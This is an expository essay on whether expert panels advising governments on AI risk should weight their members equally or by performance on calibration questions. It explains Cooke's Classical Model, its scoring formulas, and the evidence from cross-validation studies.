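# Equal or Performance-Based Weights for Expert Panels Advising on AI Risk

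## Expert panels, weights and what is at stake for AI advice

An expert panel is a group of specialists whom a government, regulator or international body asks for judgments that measurements and existing records can't supply. Such panels have advised on nuclear accidents, air pollution and climate change for decades. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments began to set them up for risks from artificial intelligence as well. To combine the members' judgments into one piece of advice, whoever runs a panel has to decide how much each member's judgment counts. The simplest method gives every member the same weight, and the main alternative gives more weight to members who do well on test questions with known answers.

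### Why governments ask panels about AI

AI systems change quickly, but researchers need time to find out what the systems do to society. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Researchers have solid data on harms from AI-generated media, but they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument for dangers that would come from more capable systems.

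Experts also disagree, sometimes very widely. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find this implausible, because they expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Others consider even human extinction a plausible outcome. Much of the dispute is over forecasts of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, and measurements of today's systems cannot settle it.

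A government deciding on AI policy can ask for an expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities or uncertainty ranges for quantities that nobody can measure directly. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* presents it as one of the few ways to pull scientific knowledge together when policy cannot wait. The *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), written by staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists circumstances that favour the procedure, including two that hold for AI: adequate data will not arrive before the decision, and reliable evidence or models conflict. It also lists circumstances that count against the procedure, and two of those may hold for AI as well. The problem may be more political than technical, and the people concerned may not regard the findings as legitimate.

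A more basic doubt is whether anybody has the relevant expertise. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science, and *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* separates topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which they do not. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008), a review of 45 expert panels, offers a usable test. Panels make sense when theories and measurements bear on a quantity that nobody can measure in practice, such as a chemical's toxicity to humans, which researchers can study by testing the chemical on other species. A panel is unnecessary for the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and impossible for the habits of a god, about which there is no science. Some questions about AI fit the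 description fairly well, but questions about extinction fit it badly because even the nearest measurements are only distantly related to extinction.

### What a panel produces

In an expert elicitation as EPA describes it, analysts write an exact question, give every expert the same binder of relevant papers, teach the experts about common errors in judging probabilities, and then interview each one privately, recording their reasons and checking their answers for consistency. A rigorous study can take several years and cost between $200,000 and $2 million. That is slow compared with the pace of AI development. Bengio and colleagues note that the length of time AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) can work alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, agents would be able to work alone more than three times as long at the end of a one-year study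 as at its start.

The *target question* is the one the panel meets to answer, and nobody knows its true answer. EPA recommends that it pass a "clairvoyant test", meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI get out of hand?" fails this test, while "Will AI-enabled cyberattacks cause more than $100 billion in damage before 2031?" comes much closer to passing, though an analyst would still have to define "AI-enabled".

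For a yes-or-no question like this one, each expert gives a single probability. For a quantity, each expert gives a *probability distribution*, which states how likely each possible value is. Analysts usually ask for only a few points on the distribution. An expert on AI-aided fraud might say that next year's losses have a 5% chance of falling below $5 billion, a 50% chance of falling below $20 billion and a 95% chance of falling below $100 billion. The span from $5 billion to $100 billion is the expert's *uncertainty range*, and the expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies within it.

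Analysts score experts with *calibration questions* (often called "seed questions"), which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analysts know or will soon learn. These can closely resemble the target questions. In one study of flood dikes in Cooke and Goossens's collection, the target questions concerned the ratio of predicted to measured water levels when the water stood more than 3.5 metres above a baseline. The calibration questions asked for the same ratio at about 2 metres, where measurements existed. General-knowledge questions are not a good substitute, because success on them does not predict success in an expert's own field.

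The analysts then combine the answers. With *equal weights*, they take a simple average of the experts' distributions. If one expert expects losses of $5 to $10 billion and another expects $50 to $100 billion, the average distribution has a peak over each range rather than a single peak at a middle figure that neither expert believes. With *performance weights*, experts who scored better on calibration questions count for more in the average. The best-known way to compute these weights is Roger Cooke's Classical Model.

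### Three experts and a 10% rule

Suppose that three experts put the probability of some serious harm from AI at 1%, 5% and 40%, and that the government has promised to require outside safety tests if the combined probability reaches 10%.

| Weights on the 1%, 5% and 40% experts | Combined probability | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 15.3% | Yes |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | About 4% | No |
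| 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | About 29% | Yes |

The second row is 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.05 × 40%, or 3.95%. The three experts' estimates are the same in every row, and only the weights differ. If the first two experts split the remaining weight equally, the rule applies once the third expert has about 19% of the total.

Equal weights don't give experts equal influence, either. In the first row, the third expert contributes 13.3 of the 15.3 percentage points, so the rule would apply even if the other two had both answered zero. When probabilities are small, one high number can raise the average a lot, while a very confident low number can barely lower it. Someone who finds this absurd might prefer the median, the middle answer, which is 5% here and would not trigger the rule. But the median will seem just as absurd to someone who thinks the third expert has seen a danger that the others missed.

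Weights have changed results in real studies too, though not always by much. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* used two elicitation formats with the same panel. In one, the combined mean was 0.14 with equal weights and 0.19 with weights based on calibration questions, so the two weightings would have given opposite results at a threshold of 0.15. In the other format, the mean was 0.10 with equal weights and 0.09 with calibration-based weights, even though two experts received more than 90% of the weight between them. Those two had given opposing answers to the main question.

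The 10% line has a parallel in AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. For 18 of the risks, the panel's mean probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years, if current practices continue, was at least 10%. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes in how they defined the levels of harm could move some risks across it. Weighting the experts differently could have the same effect.

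### Choosing members is already weighting

Leaving an expert off a panel is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. In the example, the equal-weight average is 3% without the 40% expert and 22.5% without the 1% expert. Leaving out one person can therefore keep the 10% rule from applying, just as changing the weights can, and whoever selects the panel makes that choice before anyone has answered a question.

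In EPA's pilot study of deaths from fine particles in the air, the organisers counted publications to find the scientists whom they would ask for nominations. This brought in too little expertise in toxicology and in clinical studies of humans. For the full study they also took nominations from the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit research body, which widened the pool. Even when done honestly, counting publications favours the disciplines that publish most on a topic, and a panel on AI risk chosen the same way would have the same bias.

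Even the size of a panel partly depends on factors unrelated to what the experts know. EPA cites a survey of 38 elicitation studies, almost 90% of which used 11 or fewer experts. Some theorists hold that five are usually enough, since experts who share training and sources add little to one another's judgments. A US federal agency also generally needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act to put questions to more than nine outsiders, and EPA suggests that this burden alone may be reason enough to keep panels small. EPA leaves open whether a study's sponsor should pick the experts, which gives the sponsor control over quality, or leave the choice to a third party, which looks more objective.

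An expert who scores badly on a panel can still contribute to it in a way that an uninvited expert can't. When clients ask how an expert can receive no weight, Cooke and Goossens answer that "zero weight does not mean zero value". They explain that other members have already supplied what that expert knows, and that including the expert shows how well the result would hold up without one of the other members.

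### What the panel is for

Which weights are right depends on what the result should represent. Cooke and Goossens distinguish three aims that a panel may have.

A *census* tries to survey the views of an expert community. Each view should then be weighted by how common it is in that community, so an outlier can receive very little weight. Cooke and Goossens quote advice to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that would allow an outlier on a panel of five a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. If the 40% expert received 1/100 and the other two shared the rest, the combined figure would be 3.4%. If half the field turned out to share the 40% view, that view should instead receive a weight of one half, and the figure would be 21.5%. A census therefore requires some knowledge of the field beyond the panel. It also records only what experts believe, and the number of people who hold a view is a poor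 measure of how likely it is to be true.

*Political consensus* balances interests by inviting equal numbers of experts from each stakeholder group and giving them equal weight, as the European Union and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in joint studies of the consequences of reactor accidents. In the example this yields 15.3%. For AI the groups might be companies, governments and civil society, or they might be countries, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as a group. The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, but that panel comments on a text and does not pool probabilities.

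*Rational consensus* asks the parties to accept a method before they know its result. Cooke and Goossens set four conditions for such a method. Reviewers must be able to check all the data and reproduce the result; the analysts must test the experts' numbers against reality; the scoring must reward experts for stating what they really think; and nobody may prejudge the experts. Members need not believe the combined figure, but a member who rejects it afterwards must show that the method broke a necessary condition. Disliking the result is not enough. Performance weights are the natural choice under this aim, and they require calibration questions. Cooke and Goossens say that an analyst who cannot find suitable questions should fall back on one of the other two aims, which may be the most important point in their paper for AI panels.

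The name "rational" is slightly biased, since it makes the other aims sound like bargaining or opinion polling. Equal weights can meet scientific standards too, and Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to them as long as the equal-weight combination does acceptably on the calibration questions. The harder disagreement is over what equal weights assume. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, argue that every scheme that ignores performance rests on the hypothesis that differences between experts' scores come from chance rather than lasting differences between the experts. That is a fair challenge to anyone who defends equal weights on grounds of accuracy, but it doesn't apply to someone who defends them because each group has a right to an equal say.

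Arguments about expert panels often conflate legitimacy, transparency and accountability, though a panel can have one without the others. A panel's advice is legitimate when the people it affects accept it and have good reasons to do so. Transparency means that outsiders can see who gave which judgments and how the organisers combined them. Accountability means that particular people must explain the advice and answer for it if it proves wrong. The studies that Cooke and Goossens review publish the experts' names and their estimates, but the open literature does not show which expert gave which estimate. A reader can therefore redo the calculations but cannot tell whom to ask about an estimate of 40%.

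Nuclear regulators, the volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) all had to decide how much weight to give each expert, and bodies that advise on AI now face the same choice. The question for all of them is whether weighting experts by tested performance improves the advice enough to justify the loss of legitimacy, transparency and accountability.

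## How performance weights are calculated

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out the Classical Model in a 1991 book. He named it after classical statistics because the analyst tests each expert's answers as a hypothesis against data. The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy and on how informative their answers are, multiplies the two scores to get a weight, and averages the experts' distributions using those weights.

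### Statistical accuracy

As in the fraud loss example, each expert gives a 5%, a 50% (median) and a 95% value for every question, both calibration and target. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert has judged the uncertainty well, true answers will fall into these intervals with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, start from a simpler test that uses only the outer values. If an expert gives ten ranges, each with a 90% chance of containing the truth, about one should miss. An accurate expert has a 0.07 probability of missing three or more times, 0.01 of missing four or more, and 0.002 of missing five or more. Each of these numbers is a *p-value*, the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly. Cooke's score is also a p-value, but it uses all four intervals, so an expert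 whose medians are always too low will also score badly.

For N calibration questions, let s be the share of true answers that fell into an interval and p the probability that the interval ought to have. The analyst computes

T = 2N × Σ s·ln(s/p)

where Σ adds up the four intervals, ln is the natural logarithm and an empty interval counts as zero. T is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they drift apart. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent of one another, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (3 and not 4, because the shares must add up to one). The statistical accuracy score is the probability that this distribution produces a value at least as large as T.

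Suppose experts A and B answer the same ten calibration questions. The numbers of true answers in A's four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so the shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. T is then 20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.889), or 0.89, and the score is 0.83. For B the numbers are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so T is 15.0 and the score is 0.0018. B claimed 90% confidence in each range, but six of the ten ranges did not contain the true answer.

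The score drops quickly as misses accumulate:

| Ranges that miss, out of ten | Where the true answers fall | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 |

A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall into each outer interval. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that a score of 1 takes at least 20 questions. Ranges that are too wide lower the score much less than bias does. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true answers, split evenly around the medians, still scores 0.55, but if all ten fell above the medians, the score would be about 0.001. Cooke and Goossens's collection includes a similar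 case, a study of how radioactive particles settle on the ground. Thirteen of the 14 true values lay above the median of the equal-weight combination, which scored 0.001.

Small differences between scores mean very little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave the same ranges on ten questions and differed only in four medians, which for one expert happened to equal the true answers. The formula counts an exact hit as falling below the median, so this expert's pattern became 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.39. With only ten questions, T also does not follow the chi-square distribution closely. Hanea and Nane therefore advise readers to treat scores above about 0.05 as good and not to rank experts finely within that group. The weights still reflect these fine differences because they are proportional to the scores. If the two experts were equally informative, the one with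 the perfect medians would get less than half the other's weight.

### Information

An expert could be accurate by giving ranges so wide that they're useless, so the analyst also scores how concentrated each distribution is. This requires something to compare it with. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, where there is one, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. This is the *background range*, and the analyst normally treats every point in it as equally likely. The expert's information score on the question is

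Σ p·ln(p/r)

where p is again 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, and r is the share of the background range that each interval covers. The overall score is the average across questions.

Hanea and Nane give examples in which the answer is a percentage and the background range is 0 to 100. An expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, so halving the range around the same median roughly doubles the score. An expert who gives 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15, even though that range is 60 points wide, because the expert puts nearly half of the probability between 15 and 17.

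Whether the expert is right has no bearing on the information score. Anyone can raise their own by naming narrower ranges.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy multiplied by information, and it is zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. Suppose that B's ranges are about half as wide as A's, so that A's information score is 1 and B's is 2. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, an account of a World Health Organization study of food-borne disease, calls a twofold difference in information very noticeable. Here it adds very little to B's weight, because A's product is 0.83 and B's is 0.0036, which gives A 99.6% of the weight. B would need an information score about 460 times A's to have the same weight as A.

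If expert A estimates a 5% chance that losses from a hazard will exceed a given figure and expert B estimates a 50% chance, the weighted average is 5.2% with these weights and 27.5% with equal weights.

Statistical accuracy dominates the weights because it varies far more between experts than information does. T is multiplied by the number of questions, and the p-value falls almost exponentially as T rises. The information score is an average of logarithms, so large changes in the ranges change it only slightly, and adding questions doesn't make it grow. Colson and Cooke report that within one study, experts' information scores typically vary about threefold, while their statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. On one panel of nine specialists in the North American Great Lakes, statistical accuracy ran from 0.45 down to about one billionth. Cooke wanted accuracy to dominate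 because a narrow range in the wrong place is just overconfidence. Information matters when two experts are about equally accurate. An expert who gave 40, 50 and 60 would then get about two thirds of the weight, and one who gave 30, 50 and 70 would get the other third.

### The cutoff

The analyst usually chooses the cutoff by trying each expert's statistical accuracy score in turn. Using the lowest score gives every expert some weight, while using the highest gives weight only to the most accurate expert. For each cutoff, the analyst computes the weighted average and scores it on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the cutoff that gives the highest product of accuracy and information.

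Performance weighting often leaves very few experts with any weight. On the Great Lakes panel, which estimated the damage from invasive species, two of the nine experts received all the weight. The median estimates were close to those from equal weights, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens review, one expert received all the weight.

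Analysts can also skip this optimisation. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a study of COVID-19 in English primary schools, gave some weight to all 27 teachers who answered its calibration questions, though for some the weight was negligible. One teacher with a statistical accuracy of 0.18 received about 21% of the weight, while another, whose answers were more informative but whose accuracy was about four billionths, received practically none.

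Any cutoff that admits one expert also admits everyone with a higher statistical accuracy score. In a study of office rents in Cooke and Goossens's collection, three portfolio managers scored 0.33, 0.15 and 0.02 on statistical accuracy, and the optimised cutoff gave all the weight to the one with 0.33. Adding only the 0.02 manager would have improved the combination, but any cutoff low enough to do that would also have admitted the 0.15 manager. The result was also sensitive to individual calibration questions. When the analysts removed the 16 questions one at a time, eight of the removals changed the combined distribution about as much as the experts differed from one another, because the 0.15 manager's score then fell below the 0.02 manager's.

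### Global and item weights

With *global weights*, an expert has the same weight on every question, based on their average information score over the calibration questions. With *item weights*, the analyst uses the expert's information score for each question, including each target question, so the weights change from one question to the next. The expert's statistical accuracy score is the same for every question under both methods. With item weights, an expert who knows little about one topic can give a wide range on that question, which lowers their weight on it and raises the other experts' weights.

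Item weights work only if experts can tell what they don't know. Cooke and Goossens say, on anecdotal evidence, that item weights improve as experts get more training in probability. They use global weights unless item weights perform markedly better.

### Why bluffing does not pay in the long run

Some scoring rules reward experts for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a weather forecaster earns points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes rain is 60% likely can expect 0.52 points for saying 60% and 0.60 for saying 100%. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) shows that the best strategy under this rule is always to assign 100% to the most likely outcome. Under a *strictly proper* rule, experts can expect their best score only by stating what they believe.

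Cooke proves that his weights have this property when the number of questions is large. For an honest expert whose beliefs are right, T follows the same chi-square distribution however many questions there are, so the expected accuracy score stays well above zero. If the expert misstates their beliefs, the shares settle at values that differ from 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The sum inside T then settles at a positive number, and because T is 2N times that sum, it keeps growing with the number of questions. The expert's accuracy score eventually falls below any cutoff, which makes their weight zero. Narrower ranges would raise the information score by only a limited factor, so the weight would still be zero.

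Suppose an expert trims their ranges so that they miss the true answer 30% of the time, half the misses on each side. If the true answers fall in exactly those proportions, the accuracy score is 0.10 on 20 questions, 0.006 on 40 and about one in a million on 100. An honest expert would score 1 in all three cases if the true answers fell exactly as predicted.

Real panels use far fewer than 100 questions. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed used between seven and 17, and most used ten. On ten questions, an overconfident expert may miss only three times and score 0.31, and the expert's narrower ranges make up for some of the loss. So the theorem offers much less protection on an ordinary panel than it does as the number of questions grows without limit.

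It also covers only the questions the analyst scores. An expert who cares more about the advice than about their weight could answer the calibration questions honestly and slant the target questions, and item weights would even reward a narrow range there. Some analysts mix the two kinds of question at random. According to Hanea and Nane, experts will still recognise some questions about the past as tests, but questions about things that haven't happened yet may not stand out. On AI, where many experts work for the companies under discussion, that is a good reason to prefer calibration questions about the near future.

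### Four principles and an agreement in advance

Each of Cooke's four principles for rational consensus corresponds to a part of the calculation. The analyst satisfies *scrutability and accountability* by publishing every assessment, true answer and score. The calibration questions provide *empirical control*, and the strictly proper scoring rule provides *neutrality*. For *fairness*, the analyst treats all experts equally until they are scored, regardless of reputation or seniority.

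The parties commit to the method before seeing the result, because it may give all the weight to one expert. Otherwise, those who lose out could always find reasons to object.

Cooke and Goossens say that the Classical Model satisfies the four principles but doesn't follow from them, and that other weighting schemes might do as well or better. Hanea and Nane add that a reasonable person could accept all four and still reject the model, though they know of no one who has named another condition that it violates.

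### When there are no relevant calibration questions

Performance weights depend on a judgment that the formulas can't supply. Cooke and Goossens ask whether someone who was overconfident and inaccurate on the calibration questions should have as much influence on the target questions as someone who did well. If performance on the calibration questions has no bearing on the target questions, the analyst has to fall back on a census or on political consensus. Weights based on irrelevant questions would be worse than no weights, because the advice would look tested when it wasn't.

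Hanea and Nane rank the possible questions. The best are predictions in exactly the same field as the target questions, with answers due soon after the interviews. Next come past facts from the same field and predictions from a neighbouring one, and past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. The Great Lakes panel used the best kind. Its experts estimated fish catches and days of sport fishing for 2006 before the government had published the figures. A panel on space debris used a bad set, in which experts had to estimate how many tracked particles entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. They didn't know the yearly numbers and assumed steady growth, but the real counts varied randomly from year to year.

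The question format also has to match, which is an obstacle for AI panels. The standard model needs three values per question, but experts give only a single probability for a yes-or-no event such as a catastrophe. Cooke proposed a version for events, in which experts sort them into probability bins, typically 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Hanea and Nane report that analysts have rarely used this version, that the standard software doesn't include it, that it needs many more calibration questions and that analysts shouldn't mix the two versions in one study. With those bins, an expert who believes 1% and one who believes 5% would both have to choose 10%. An AI panel might reasonably use performance weights for fraud losses, where experts can be tested on both last year's figures and next year's, and report the spread of opinion on extinction without performance weights.

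### What the analyst still decides

The analyst chooses the inputs to the performance measures. Cooke and Goossens write that "it is impossible to tweak these measures for extra-scientific expediency," but this is true only of the formulas once the inputs are set. They acknowledge in a footnote that the analysts in the space debris study set the number of questions that counted to make the combined result look as good as possible. The analysts have since dropped the practice.

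The number of questions, N, strongly affects the weights. An analyst can reduce N in the formula without changing the shares, and the standard software has an option for this. Counting A's and B's ten questions as five would raise A's accuracy score to 0.93, B's accuracy score to 0.057, and B's share of the weight from 0.4% to 11%. Hanea and Nane advise using the option only to compare studies with different numbers of questions.

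There can be a good reason to use it, though. The p-value assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts whose probabilities were correct and gave them 30 questions with a common influence. The usual score fell below 0.05 for about a quarter of them, instead of the expected 5% or so. One of the real panels that Calleo re-examined was asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions, so a single worldwide surge could have made every expert look wrong on all eight questions. By Calleo's main estimate, that panel's 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, though the figure depends on how one models the dependence. When Calleo assumed that the questions in 45 published studies were equivalent to only half as many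 independent ones, more than 5% of the weight moved in 44% of the studies. Questions about next year's scores on several AI benchmarks would have the same flaw, since one surprisingly good model could push all the answers above every expert's median.

The analyst also chooses the background range. A wider range makes all the experts look informative and hides the differences between them. If the range in the percentage example were 200 points wide instead of 100, with the same centre, the expert who gave 40, 50 and 60 would score about 1.5 times as much as the one who gave 30, 50 and 70, instead of twice as much. When answers span several orders of magnitude, analysts usually switch to a logarithmic scale, and Hanea and Nane say that analysts make this choice from experience, without a theory to guide them. Every expert's values help set the range, so even an expert with no weight affects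 the result. In a study of ice sheets, removing one such expert cut the combination's accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3.

Scores can also depend on the software used to calculate them. Cooke compared his published scores with those that Lin and Cheng had computed for what should have been the same studies. For a panel on groundwater, the performance-weighted combination had a score of 2.11 in his table and 0.95 in theirs. He could explain only a few of the discrepancies, partly by old code that handled very low p-values crudely.

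An agreement to "use the Classical Model" therefore leaves several choices to the analyst. To bind the analyst as well as the experts, the parties would have to agree before the first interview on the calibration questions, the number that counts, the background range, the rule for the cutoff, and whether to use global or item weights.

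## Whether performance weights improve accuracy

Scoring experts is worth the effort only if the weights improve the panel's answers to the target questions. The correct answers often stay unknown for decades, so researchers have tested performance weights on calibration questions instead.

In the easier test, which is *in-sample*, the analyst scores the combined distribution on the same questions that set the weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied this test to 33 panels that had used the Classical Model since 2006, and performance weights beat equal weights on 32 of them. This is weak evidence because the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the highest score on those same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same objection to Cooke and Goossens's comparison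 of 45 panels.

An *out-of-sample* test is fairer. The analyst computes the weights from some of the calibration questions, scores the combination on the rest, and repeats this with different questions held out. Colson and Cooke recommend holding out a fifth of the questions. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to hold out two, and they average the results over all 45.

### What counts as better

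In these tests, the "better" combination has the higher product of statistical accuracy and information on the hidden questions. It can score higher by being more statistically accurate or by giving narrower ranges, and doubling the information score makes up for halving the accuracy score. The product does not measure how close the combination's median is to the truth.

Results for a single panel are rough because, with two hidden questions and the usual three values per question, only five accuracy scores are possible, from 0.007 to 0.94. The case for performance weights therefore depends on the number of panels in which they outperform equal weights.

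Clemen ran the first out-of-sample comparison of equal and performance-based weights (*Comment on Cooke's classical method*, 2008), and Cooke responded with his own (*Response to discussants*, 2008). Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, and later Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, reused mostly the same older panels. Colson and Cooke then tested newer panels, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended that set to 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions (*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 2020).

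| Test | Questions hidden each time | Where performance weights did better | Probability of at least this many wins by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | One | 9 of 14 panels | 0.21 |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 runs on 13 panels | 0.005 |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | One | Significantly better over 28 panels | |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | One | No significant difference over 40 panels | |
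| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | Every possible number | 45 of 62 panels | 0.0002 |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | A fifth | 26 of 33 panels | 0.0007 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | A fifth | 42 of 49 panels | 0.0000002 |

These seven tests share data, so they are not independent evidence. The 49 panels include the 33, and the earlier tests drew on one older collection. Eggstaff and colleagues also split panels with many questions into several panels with the same experts and fewer questions each. Colson and Cooke removed the duplicates and merged the old and new collections, which left 73 panels. Performance weights beat equal weights on 54 of them (74%) when the score was averaged over every number of hidden questions.

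The tests that favoured performance weights least hid one question at a time. Cooke checked half of Clemen's panels and confirmed the numbers, but argued that the procedure is biased. Hiding a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the combination is then tested on that same question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who put the probability of heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the combined probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst hides one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. Hiding a head likewise lowers the combined probability of heads to 32%, so the combination does badly every time.

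The bias is real, but the coin example uses a simpler weighting rule than Cooke's and doesn't show how much of Clemen's weak result the bias explains. Cooke's own test avoided the bias by using each half of the questions to predict the other half, but it had the weakness of counting every panel twice.

### Narrower ranges, slightly less accuracy

Performance weights do better overall in these tests because they are more informative, not because they are more accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi report a mean out-of-sample accuracy score of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5, so both are reasonably accurate, but equal weights score higher. In Colson and Cooke's panels, performance weights had an information score about twice as high, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide.

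Whether that is a good trade depends on the decision. A health agency deciding how much vaccine to buy may find a range half as wide very useful. A regulator who worries mainly about the worst case has more reason to want wide ranges, because a range that is too narrow can leave it out.

The size of the gain also depends on having at least one accurate expert. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found that performance weights scored on average 2.1 times as high as equal weights when the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high when it was below.

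Performance weights do worse than equal weights on some panels. On a panel Colson and Cooke call San Diego, performance weights scored 0.61 in-sample and equal weights scored 0.36, but out of sample, performance weights scored less than half as much as equal weights. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts could run the out-of-sample test on each new panel and use equal weights where performance weights fail it. A panel on AI risk could write that rule into its agreement before the first interview.

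### Point estimates

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared three ways of getting a single best estimate from a panel. The usual way, averaging the experts' medians, had errors 1.65 times as large as the median of the performance-weighted distribution and 1.46 times as large as the median of the equally weighted distribution. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for whole distributions and averaging those. Errors were only about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights, and this probably overstates the benefit of performance weights, because the same questions were used to set the weights and measure the errors.

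One example comes from a panel on food-borne illness. Of 11,277 samples of ground beef, 200 had tested positive for salmonella. The average of 48 experts' median estimates was 533, because a few high guesses pulled it up. The medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

In an out-of-sample comparison by Eggstaff and colleagues, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of about 75 million predictions. All of these predictions came from reshuffling the same 62 sets of answers, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

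The comparison also depends on how analysts compute equal weights. Some average the experts' percentiles instead of their distributions, which makes performance weights look much better than they do against a proper average of distributions. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which excludes everything that either expert considered likely. Colson and Cooke report that combinations of this kind failed a 5% accuracy test on 18 of 33 panels. Analysts who make claims about "equal weights" therefore need to state which average they used.

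### The scrambled-panel test

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested the hypothesis that experts' scores differ only by chance, for example because someone was tired or a question happened to suit them. For each calibration question, they randomly reassigned the experts' answers among the panel's members, so that a "scrambled expert" might have one person's answer to the first question and another person's answer to the second. They did this 1,000 times for each panel and compared the scrambled panels' scores with the real panel's.

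Scrambling does not affect the equally weighted combination, but it tends to even out the experts' accuracy. Experts A and B in the earlier example had accuracy scores of 0.83 and 0.0018, an average of 0.42. If they swapped half their answers at random, each would typically miss about four times in ten and score about 0.10. A real panel that scores far above its scrambled versions therefore probably contains people who are more accurate than the others across many questions.

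If chance explained everything, the real panel's average accuracy would be higher than that of 95% of its scrambled versions on two or three of the 49 panels, but it was higher on 20. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi estimate that the experts may be interchangeable on about a fifth of the panels.

The differences are also large. About three quarters of the 530 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, so they would fail a test at the 5% level. Calleo found the same proportion among 453 experts in 45 studies from the older collection. When he treated their questions as equivalent to only half as many independent ones, the share fell to about 53%, which is still very high for people organisers had chosen as experts.

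Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi also argue that anyone who rejects the chance explanation must reject the claim that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. This doesn't follow. Performance weights can help only if experts really differ, but the analyst also has to estimate those differences from about ten questions, and weights based on bad estimates can be worse than equal ones. The scrambling test gives strong evidence that experts differ, but little evidence that the analyst can estimate the differences well enough.

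### Weights that swing between nothing and everything

The best evidence on the second condition comes from a 2018 panel on ice sheets and sea level, which had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi left out three questions at a time, in all 560 possible ways, and recomputed the weights. Only eight experts ever received weight, and seven of them had a weight of zero in some versions and 100% in others.

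So the choice of three questions could decide which single person's judgment became the panel's. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi accept that their data support the weighting method but not any particular set of weights. A public body using the method could truthfully say that it does well on average, but would have trouble explaining why it had relied on one expert rather than another.

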